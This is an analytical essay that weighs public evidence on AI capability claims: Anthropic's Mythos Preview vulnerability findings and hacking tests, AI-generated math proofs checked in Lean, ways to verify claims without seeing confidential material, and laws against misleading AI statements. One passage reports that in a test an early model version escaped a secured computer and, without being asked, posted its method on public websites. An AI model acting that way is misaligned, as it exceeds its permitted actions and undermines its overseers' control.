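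The totals since November 2025 cover every Claude model that Anthropic has used for this work, so they are weaker evidence about Mythos Preview than they look. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the 94.2% also includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. The firms have reviewed only a sixth of the 37,966 candidates, and Anthropic prioritizes the most serious ones, so the rest may contain more false alarms.

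In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) checked Anthropic's public ledger of findings on behalf of VulnCheck, nearly five months after the launch. He found 202 flaws marked as fixed and 245 entries withdrawn, so he doubted the true-positive rate. But Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details and creates a new one, so the 245 are not all false alarms. Garrity also found 421 repairs listed on the dashboard but only 202 in the ledger. Outsiders cannot resolve this discrepancy.

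Maintainers can see the same reports differently. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer program curl, looked into five findings from Mythos and found that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a vulnerability. That is a poor result, but it comes from a single project. With reports going to hundreds of projects, a few would get results this poor by chance.

### How severe they are

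In April, Anthropic based its claim about severity on 198 reports that its contractors had reviewed. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases, and Carlini and colleagues extrapolated from this to thousands of serious flaws. The extrapolation was shaky because Anthropic had sent its contractors the most serious-looking reports rather than a random sample.

The larger review published in May was less flattering. Reviewers checked 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed 62.4% as that serious and found that another 28% were real but milder. Anthropic applied the 62.4% to all 6,202 flaws with those ratings and estimated that nearly 3,900 were serious. It also said that its partners had found more than 10,000 in their own software, a total that outsiders cannot check.

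Maintainers have been stricter than the reviewers. Garrity looked at findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The maintainers therefore agreed with at most 56% of Claude's high or critical ratings, and with fewer if they gave those ratings to any flaws Claude had rated lower. Maintainers usually know better than a reviewer whether an attacker could reach the faulty code, though some may play down flaws in their own work.

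These findings are an early batch and probably unrepresentative. But if only half of the model's 6,202 high and critical ratings were correct, there would still be about 3,100 serious flaws. Anthropic's claim of "thousands" is therefore probably right, but a maintainer who receives a single report from the model should not rely on its severity rating.

### How much help the model had

Carlini and colleagues say the model found almost all of the flaws they describe without human intervention after a first prompt that essentially asked it to look for a vulnerability. But people had chosen the software and built the harness, which divided each program among many copies of the model and used another copy to discard trivial finds. Contractors checked the most serious results before Anthropic reported them.

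The model also needed many attempts. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, during about a thousand runs that cost just under $20,000 in total. The successful run cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues note that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The search was still cheap, because the $20,000 also paid for several dozen other findings.

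Anthropic reported that engineers with no formal security training asked the model for a working attack in the evening and had one by morning. This is some evidence that the model can replace security expertise. But the engineers worked for the company that built the model, and an outsider using a chat window might have done worse.

The best outside evidence that the model can work alone comes from AISI, although it concerns attacking networks rather than finding unknown flaws. AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

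*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts in May. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. According to The Decoder, no model, including the earlier Mythos, had completed Cooling Tower before.

AISI tested the model on networks that were easier targets than a well-run company's would be. Anthropic's card describes outside tests on networks with no active defences and little monitoring, and concludes that the model could on its own attack small companies with weak security. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* concluded from AISI's April results that the model could not reliably carry out such attacks on hardened networks.

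### Whether other models could do the same

Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with its own earlier model, Opus 4.6, which tried several hundred times to turn known flaws in Firefox into working attacks and succeeded twice. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The card shows that this lead is narrower than it sounds, because nearly every success relied on the same two flaws. Across the experiments, Mythos Preview used four distinct flaws and Opus 4.6 used one. The test also left out some of the browser's normal defences. Even so, Mythos Preview was far more reliable than Opus 4.6.

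Mythos Preview had a smaller lead in finding flaws. It scored 83% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can rediscover known vulnerabilities from a description, while Opus 4.6 scored 67%. Anthropic acknowledged in May that many generally available models could already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws using Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had fixed in an earlier version of Firefox using Opus 4.6, but Anthropic does not say how much searching produced each total.

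Other people's work also overlaps with the announcement. Carlini and colleagues mention that an independent company got Opus 4.6 to exploit one of their showcase flaws, in the FreeBSD operating system, though only with human guidance, which Mythos Preview did not need. VulnCheck noted in June that AISLE, a company that finds flaws with AI, had discovered and repaired a vulnerability in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, well before Anthropic reported it.

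AISLE also tried to reproduce some of Anthropic's findings with smaller models. This sort of test tells us less if a person has already picked out the few lines that contain the flaw. The smaller model then only has to explain what is wrong with those lines, whereas Mythos Preview had to find them among hundreds of files. A fair test would give both models the whole program and count how often each raised a false alarm over sound code.

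OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released later in April, soon came close. In AISI's May results it completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, as many as Mythos Preview had in April and half as many as the newer version. Ten attempts per model are too few to establish that a model with 6 successes is better than one with 3. If two equally good models made ten attempts each and had nine successes in total, the chance that a given one of them had at least six would be about 18%. Epoch AI, which compiled the public evidence in June, noted that sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 performed equally well on a range of other cyber benchmarks.

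Bruce Schneier, a prominent security expert, went further in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, saying it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. His claim is reasonable if he means finding flaws in June, because rivals had caught up on several tests by then. The evidence that Mythos was better is stronger for carrying out attacks. In April, Mythos Preview did better on The Last Ones than any other model AISI had tested, it beat Anthropic's earlier models in the Firefox experiment, and XBOW, a security company that tested it, called it a "significant step up" on a benchmark of attacks on websites.

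Gary Marcus argued that Mythos Preview was close to the existing trend in AI progress. Anthropic had reached the opposite conclusion in its system card, using an index that combines hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. On that index, its models' scores had risen between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast in the recent period as in the earlier one, depending on where Anthropic divided the periods. Anthropic cautioned that few of the benchmarks were hard enough to place the new model precisely and that a different selection could change the result. Outsiders can't rerun the calculation without the internal scores, so the index does little to refute Marcus.

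Even if Marcus is right about general ability, the model could still be newly dangerous, because an attack succeeds only if every step does. A model that gets each of 32 independent steps right 90% of the time will finish about 3% of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 97% of the time will finish about 38%. AISI's April results fit this pattern. Mythos Preview got about a third further than Opus 4.6 on average, but it finished three times and Opus 4.6 never did.

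### Whether a general release would have done harm

The strongest reason to expect harm was the backlog of repairs. If Anthropic had sold the model without safeguards in April, attackers could have run the same searches while more than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired. They would have needed only one useful flaw in software their target used, but maintainers had to repair them all. Some volunteer maintainers were already so overloaded that they asked Anthropic to slow down its reports.

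Sceptics pointed out in response that GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos Preview and that no catastrophe followed its launch. This is weak evidence, for the same reason that outsiders could learn little about GPT-2 from months without visible misuse. Victims may not discover a break-in for months, and may never learn which tools the attacker used. OpenAI also released GPT-5.5 with safeguards, so its launch doesn't show what would happen if a company released such a model without them.

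Anthropic's warning was also narrower than "too dangerous to release" suggests, because it was mainly about hacking. In the card, Anthropic judged, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk of catastrophe from new biological or chemical weapons would have stayed low even after a general release.

The card does report a different problem, which would have made any release riskier. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher running the test. The model succeeded, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions, and admitted it had not understood the risk when it first gave its staff the model in February. Outsiders cannot check these accounts, but a company has little reason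 to invent incidents that make its precautions look poor.

In its 22 May update, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. Eighteen days later it put Claude Fable 5 on general sale. Fable 5 scored 80.0% on SWE-bench Pro and Mythos Preview scored 77.8%, according to figures collected by R&D World (2026), so the model on sale was no weaker at programming. Anthropic had written in May that it expected to finish much stronger safeguards soon, but on launch day outsiders couldn't tell whether it had finished them or lowered its standard.

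Fable 5's record since then can't show what would have happened if Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview without safeguards.

### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Anthropic has given the same reason throughout for restricting the model. In the April card, it wrote that it had done so "largely" because of the model's hacking ability. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) repeated this in May and added that the model's skill at combining flaws into complete attacks had been the greatest worry. A footnote in the card states that the company's safety framework did not require the decision. Anthropic could therefore have sold the model without breaking its own rules, and it gave up revenue by not doing so.

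How much revenue Anthropic gave up by limiting the release depends on whether it could have served the public. One rival explanation for the limit is that Mythos Preview needed too much computing power to offer to everyone. Its price offers some support for this. At $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, it cost about three times what OpenAI charged for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A company short of chips would find it much easier to supply 50 customers than millions. But the price is a poor guide to running costs, because customers may have been willing to pay more for the strongest model.

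In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model and should cost about the same to run, but it restricted only Mythos 5. Computing cost can't explain that difference. It may still have been a factor in April, since Anthropic could have acquired more computing power or made its models cheaper to run by June.

Another rival explanation is customer strategy. Early access tied some of the world's largest software companies more closely to Anthropic, and three of them, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sell access to its models. Anthropic could expect the $100 million in credits to turn some partners into paying customers. The publicity was also valuable. Schneier called Glasswing a "fantastic PR move" and complained that journalists had repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically.

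The restriction on Mythos 5 doesn't count against this explanation, because a company can charge more for access that others can't get. In October Anthropic replaced the original arrangement with three tiers of access for security professionals, which is also consistent with both explanations. The partners maintain much of the software that attackers would target, so Anthropic would have chosen them even if safety had been its only concern. They are also some of the customers it would most want to please.

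The motives are compatible, and Anthropic's word "largely" allows for others. Internal records from March 2026 could help show how much each one mattered, especially any estimate of how many customers Anthropic's computers could have served. Anthropic has not published such an estimate.

### A verdict on each claim

| Claim | Verdict on the evidence to November 2026 | Evidence that could change it |
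|---|---|---|
| The flaws are real | Supported | Many false alarms in a random sample of the findings that nobody has reviewed |
| They are severe | Partly supported: probably thousands are, but the model rates too many as serious | Maintainers' own ratings of a random sample |
| The model found them with little help | Partly supported: true of single runs, less so of the whole programme | An outside team's record of the human work behind each find |
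| Other models could not do the same | Partly supported: strongest for attacks in early April, weak for finding flaws, and out of date within weeks | Tests of several models on whole programs, with equal budgets and false alarms counted |
| General release would have been harmful | Untested | Traces of real attacks by people using a similar model without safeguards |
| Danger was the reason for withholding it | Partly supported: the decision was voluntary and the explanation consistent, but commercial motives also fit | Internal records of the decision and of the computing power available |

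## Checking a claim without seeing the confidential material

Outsiders did not need to use Claude Mythos Preview to confirm that it had found real flaws, because each repair was evidence. A written mathematical proof can be even stronger evidence, since a computer can check it no matter who or what produced it. When the evidence must stay secret, cryptography and special hardware may still let outsiders test part of a claim.

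### Proofs that a computer can check

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced on 6 October 2026 that the company was publishing a broad range of results from an unreleased model. The release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation in which the model faced roughly 4,000 problems.

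Many of the manuscripts come with code in Lean. A small program at Lean's core, the kernel, checks each step of a proof against basic rules of logic and rejects any proof with a gap, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

The manuscripts without Lean code are weaker evidence. OpenAI withdrew three of them within a day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI revised 14 others and that a company representative said about half the results had been released without full verification.

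Lean code may also prove something other than what the manuscript claims. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, counts 290 OpenAI theorems that come with Lean code. For around 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary, and OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. Without those 38, about 252 results remain, or 35% of the 722.

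Someone also has to check that the code states the theorem correctly. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Someone writing this carelessly in Lean might allow zero, which would make the statement false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that version, so the mistake would probably be noticed. A mistake that made the theorem too easy would be more dangerous, because Lean could accept a proof of the wrong statement.

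Lean itself has had bugs. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, shows a nonsensical proof of the theorem that Lean marked as correct. Two of Lean's ways of evaluating the same expression gave different answers, and from that contradiction one could "prove" anything. Lean can list every assumption behind a proof, and the list for this one contained an extra entry that revealed the trick. The firm found the bug while working with GPT-5.6, so a model rewarded for finished proofs could plausibly find one too.

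### The Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released on 20 November 2026, has passed much stricter checks. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, and Alpöge's attempt at a conventional text reached more than 250,000 pages. The day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics, certified the proof in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* describes a public page where Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, recorded further tests.

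| Possible fault | How mathematicians checked for it |
|---|---|
| The code proves a different theorem | Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it |
| The code doesn't run | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same proof file |
| The proof relies on a hidden assumption | The five central theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms |
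| Lean has a bug | Checkers written in several programming languages accepted the proof; two of them come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false one |
| Malicious code interferes with the check | The checkers worked on an exported copy that could not run any code |

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo separately checked the proof and found no errors, according to ilsoftware.it's *Una delle prove matematiche più importanti di sempre passa il controllo*. The proof is therefore almost certainly correct. But in late November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years (International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*). Acceptance may take time. Daniel Litt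 of the University of Toronto called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said no human understands it yet.

Alpöge announced the proof a day after Anthropic's shares began trading. In his note, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026), he called the timing "horrible" and denied any cynical motive. Readers can believe the theorem without judging his motives, because the checkers would accept the same file regardless.

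### What a correct proof leaves out

A published proof doesn't show how often the model failed. The 372 groups of results amount to about 9% of the 4,000 problems, but this isn't a success rate. OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so it may have left out easier successes. Sutherland wants the company to also publish the problems its model failed to solve. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own account, there are thousands.

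Without data on the failures, it is hard to work out the total computing power used per success. OpenAI says the average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If the model had spent that long on each of the 4,000 problems, the total would be 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each group of published results.

Even a stated price can be ambiguous. When OpenAI released ten other proofs in August, it said the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000 (quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). The wording suggests a total for all ten, but Willison (2026) took it as the price of each. He also noticed that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many problems it had spent as much on without solving them.

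Anthropic disclosed more that month about its own result on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. Yeniçağ's *Matematiğin 150 yıllık dev kilitlerinden birine yapay zekâ eli değdi* reports that Claude worked for about a day and a half, tried 650 ideas and produced 31 million tokens of output. That output would cost about $3,900 at the $125 per million tokens that Anthropic charged for Mythos Preview. The figure includes the failed ideas, so it is more informative than the price of a successful attempt alone. Anthropic also acknowledged that the result was a by-product of a failed attempt on the Riemann hypothesis.

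Outsiders can't tell from a proof how much people helped, either. OpenAI said that most of its October results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). But a prompt can contain the crucial idea, and OpenAI didn't publish the prompts. An advisory group of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind such results (Business Standard, *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*). OpenAI gave estimates of the computing power but didn't name the model.

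Alpöge says he steered the work on the Riemann hypothesis towards the right setting and Claude supplied the decisive step. He didn't say which version of Claude he used. Business Today, citing Axios, reports that it was an unreleased research version, so outsiders can't give the same problem to the same model and see how far it gets alone.

People also dispute whose ideas a proof contains. In September OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Alpöge and another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, had been working on it, and they accused the company of gaining access to their data and using their ideas. OpenAI denied this. Confirming every line of the solution in Lean would not help settle the dispute.

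A correct proof may not be new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the list, explained that "open" there meant only that he knew of no solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found existing papers that Bloom had missed.

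### Publishing a fingerprint first

The fingerprints of undisclosed software flaws that Carlini and colleagues published in April are an example of what cryptographers call a hash commitment.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, turns "hello" into 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 that begin 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown file from its string. Using a hash to commit to a description of a software flaw takes four steps.

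1. The finder describes the flaw in a file and adds a long random number.
2. The finder computes the file's hash and publishes it, somewhere that fixes the date.
3. After the maintainers have repaired the flaw, the finder publishes the file.
4. Anyone can hash the file and compare the result with the string published earlier.

The random number protects contents that are easy to guess. If a developer published the hash of a percentage with one decimal place and no random number, an outsider could hash all 1,001 possible scores and see which one matched.

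A developer that wanted to change its account later would have to prepare two files with the same hash. With SHA-256, finding such a pair takes about 2^128 attempts, and a machine making a billion billion attempts a second would need about 11 trillion years.

If the strings match, outsiders know that Anthropic had written the description by the earlier date. They still need the maintainers' repair, or their own test, to know that the flaw was real. A dishonest company could also publish fingerprints of a hundred guesses and reveal only the correct ones. Readers can check for this by comparing the number of fingerprints a company published with the number of files it later revealed.

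### Registering tests in advance

A developer could use the same method to show that it hasn't left bad results out of a system card. Before testing, it would write an entry for each planned test, listing the model version, harness, token limit, number of runs, marking rule and the result that would change its decision. It would hash each entry separately and publish the hashes. Outsiders would then know how many tests the developer had planned, but not what the entries contained.

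At launch, the developer would reveal the entries and report a result for each. It could keep an entry about biological weapons secret, or show it only to an outside evaluator, but readers would still know it existed.

A developer could defeat the scheme by running its tests privately and registering only those that went well. Requiring registration before the model finished training would make this harder, and an auditor with records of computing use might catch it. The developer could also register several lists and reveal only the most flattering one. To prevent that, each model would need a single list, kept somewhere the developer can't edit.

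Eleven mathematicians ran something close to this in February 2026. They gave AI systems a week to solve First Proof, a set of ten unpublished problems from their own research, and kept their answers encrypted until the week was over. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) contains an unreleased model's attempts at all ten. OpenAI's chief scientist first thought the model had solved at least six, then withdrew one of the claims, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems*. Outsiders chose the problems and fixed their number, so five out of ten is easier to interpret than 722 manuscripts from 4,000 problems.

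### Testing inside secure hardware

When a developer won't share its model and an evaluator won't share its questions, they could run the questions on the model in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read.

Both sides would first inspect the program that will run the test. The enclave loads the program, hashes it and signs the hash with a key built into the chip, so each side can confirm remotely that the agreed program is running. The developer then sends in its model and the evaluator its questions, both encrypted. The program runs the model, marks the answers and releases only the score. Epoch AI could have used such a system to avoid sending its held-out FrontierMath questions unencrypted through OpenAI's computers.

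In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software, tried the approach with Anthropic and AISI, using a small public model and public questions as stand-ins for secret ones. Two years later it was still far from routine. Charnock and colleagues point out that enclaves require all parties to be online at once. They think enclaves and similar tools must become more efficient on large computations and easier to operate before evaluators can rely on them at scale.

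In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) recommend enclaves as one layer of protection alongside contracts and physical security. They would prefer evaluators to work on the developer's premises but considered this unfeasible at the time. METR's arrangement at Anthropic suggests that on-site work has since become practical for at least one evaluator.

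Both sides have to trust the chipmaker, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from commercial enclaves. The developer could also load a weaker model than the one it sells. To guard against this, the enclave could publish a hash of the model's weights with the score, and an auditor could compare that hash with the hash of the model serving customers.

Secrecy also makes it harder to test a model well, because an evaluator who gets only a score can't examine the answers and reasoning behind it. The developer and evaluator could agree to release those too, but that would reveal some of what the enclave was meant to protect.

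### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, one party can convince another that a calculation on secret data gave a stated result, without revealing the data. The proof is mathematical, so the evaluator doesn't have to trust a chip.

To prove a test score, a developer would first publish a cryptographic commitment to its model's weights. It would then run the model on each question and produce a proof that those weights gave the answer. The evaluator would check the proofs and mark the answers. This simple version keeps the weights secret but shows the developer the questions, so it doesn't protect a held-out test.

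Producing the proofs takes far more computing power than running the model. *zkLLM* (Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang, 2024) reported proving a run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. At 15 minutes each, proofs for 1,000 questions would take one machine 250 hours, or about ten days, and would cost $500 if the machine rented for $2 an hour.

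A developer could easily manage that, but the leading models are probably many times larger than 13 billion parameters, and an agent may run for hours on a single task. Proof systems of this kind also work with whole numbers, so the developer must first convert the model's fractions. The proof then covers the converted model, which may behave slightly differently from the one on sale.

Zero-knowledge proofs could also strengthen Anthropic's hashes, which show only that a file exists. Cryptographers have built proofs that someone knows an input that breaks a given program, without revealing the input. A company could publish such a proof before the maintainers repair the flaw, to show that its attack works.

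But neither an enclave nor a zero-knowledge proof can show that a test was well chosen or brought out everything the model can do. GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 could both carry valid proofs. A developer that wanted a low score on a dangerous ability could use a weaker harness and produce a valid proof of the result. If it had registered the harness in advance, readers could at least see that choice and ask why it hadn't used a stronger one.

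## Legal penalties for false or misleading claims

Readers have a reason to believe a developer that would lose money by misleading them, even if it hasn't registered its tests or run them in a secure enclave. Several laws create that risk for AI companies. They cover different statements, so the enforcer and the standard of proof may differ for a sentence about catastrophe in a system card, a score on a sales page and a warning in a prospectus.

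| Law | Statements covered | Who can sue or fine | What they must prove | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk, how the developer manages it, and whether it follows its safety framework | California's attorney general | The statement was materially false or misleading; honest and reasonable mistakes are exempt | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | Information given to the EU's AI Office | European Commission | Intent or negligence | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
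| Federal Trade Commission Act | Claims likely to affect customers' choices | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | The claim misled people or lacked evidence; intent is unnecessary | Usually an order first, then penalties for breaking it |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Business practices likely to deceive the public | The attorney general and some other public lawyers | The public was likely to be deceived; intent is unnecessary | Up to $2,500 per violation |
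| Securities Act, section 11 | The registration statement for a share offering | People who bought the offered shares | A material error or omission; intent is unnecessary | The shares' fall below the offering price |
| Securities rule 10b-5 | Any statement connected with trading in securities | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Intent or recklessness | Investors' losses, or SEC penalties |

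### Statements about catastrophe

*California SB 53* (2025) forbids the developer of a frontier model (one trained with more than 10^26 operations) to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or its management of that risk. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead people about whether it follows its own safety framework. The ban could apply to a blog post or an interview, since it is not limited to system cards.

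Its subject is narrow, though, because a risk is catastrophic under the act only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. A false claim that a model cannot help make a biological weapon would be covered, but a false claim that it writes better code than a rival's model would not.

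The act's wording would also cover an exaggerated warning, because it doesn't distinguish between overstating a risk and understating it. In practice, prosecutors have less reason to pursue false alarms, which rarely leave obvious victims.

The ban does not apply to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a developer announces that its model can't help with a dangerous virus, and a later test proves that it can. The exception would probably protect the developer if it had properly tested a helpful-only version, which is one that doesn't refuse such questions. If it had tested only a version that refuses them, it might have believed the announcement but had no reasonable basis for it, and so could have broken the law. However, what counts as reasonable testing is open to argument because the field has few settled standards.

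SB 53 also lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. A developer that cited public safety to hide an embarrassing result would therefore have to keep evidence that could be used against it. The redaction rules would not cover a result that the developer never included in its transparency report.

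The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for the companies concerned. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in that much revenue about every 16 minutes. The act doesn't define what counts as one violation, so a false sentence repeated in several documents might count more than once. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that members of the public cannot sue over a false statement. Frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue are subject to the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk but not to the penalty.

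The first public accusation came in February 2026, within weeks of the act taking effect. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for such a capable model (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI read the requirement more narrowly and said it had complied. Vague wording in a framework therefore protects the company that wrote it, because a prosecutor must first establish what the company promised.

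### What regulators can see

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must send the AI Office a report on the risks and safeguards of each of their most advanced models. They only have to publish a summary, and only if that would help to assess or reduce the risks. They may leave commercially sensitive details out of the summary.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can also fine them for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request for information. A developer with turnover of $20 billion in the previous year could be fined up to $600 million, which is 600 times SB 53's maximum for one violation.

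The threat of a penalty makes a developer's confidential report to the AI Office more trustworthy than a press release, but readers can't see the report. They benefit indirectly, because a developer that tells the public one thing and the AI Office another gives the regulator evidence of the contradiction. This helps only if someone at the regulator notices and decides to act.

An early version of California's SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, which could have helped the regulator notice false claims, but lawmakers dropped the requirement, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits from 2028. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has higher penalties for repeat offenders than California. Violations, which include making false statements, carry penalties of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after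 that.

Audits could raise a developer's expected penalty more than the larger fines would. If a regulator catches one false statement in ten, a $3 million penalty costs the developer an average of $300,000 per false statement. If audits raise the detection rate to one in two, a $1 million penalty costs it an average of $500,000.

### Evidence before advertising

American advertisers must have evidence for a factual claim before they make it. The FTC has applied this rule since the 1970s under its power to stop deceptive business practices. How much evidence an advertiser needs depends on the product, the harm a false claim could do, the cost of testing and what experts in the field would expect. An advertiser that claims a particular level of proof, such as a test score, must have it.

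The FTC can act if a company had no reasonable basis for a claim, even if the claim later turns out to be true, and it doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive. This makes the law unusually useful to someone judging a claim about a secret test.

In 2025 the FTC took action against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the tool was only 53% accurate on general text, because the company had built it for academic writing. Frontier developers could make a similar mistake by quoting a score obtained with a special harness as if customers would get the same results. They need no study to support vague praise such as "our smartest model yet", because courts and regulators call it puffery and assume that nobody relies on it.

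The FTC's weakness is that it usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim under its general powers. Instead, it obtains an order, and the company pays penalties only if it breaks that order. Workado had to stop making unsupported claims and tell its customers about the case, but paid nothing.

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had been investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies since that summer over possible risks to consumers (CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). Two weeks later it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. Its spokesperson said it wanted information about potential consumer protection violations (CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

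The FTC did not publish the subpoenas. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports, citing an unnamed source who spoke to Axios, that the subpoenas asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and privacy information. If that is right, FTC lawyers could compare each company's advertising with its own records. The FTC had announced no charges against either company by early December, and a subpoena is not evidence that it will.

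### What the states accuse OpenAI of

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's court (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). News reports sometimes describe these eight suits as one.

The cases are about ChatGPT as a consumer product. The states allege that OpenAI marketed it as safe, including for children, while designing it in ways that encouraged emotional dependence and reinforced users' delusions (TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*). They also allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to harm themselves or others (the Associated Press' *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children*, 2026). The states argue that OpenAI's conduct broke their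 consumer protection laws and created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community.

None of these central allegations concerns a secret evaluation or a claim about biological weapons, but the remedies sought do involve frontier models. Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* says the states as a group demand that OpenAI stop developing self-improving models unless it can show that the models are aligned with human values. TheWrap attributes a similar demand to Arkansas alone.

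Florida sued OpenAI in June, and its Attorney General also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. Personal liability would give an executive more reason to check a statement than a fine on his company would. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the complaint challenges specific assurances, including LinkedIn advertisements telling parents that ChatGPT had "always-on teen safety protections". Its evidence includes a study in which about 45% of chatbots' answers about world events contained errors or misrepresented the news. That study covers several companies' chatbots and is weak evidence of whether the protections for teenagers worked. Specific assurances are easier to test in court than general ones, but the evidence has to address the assurance being challenged.

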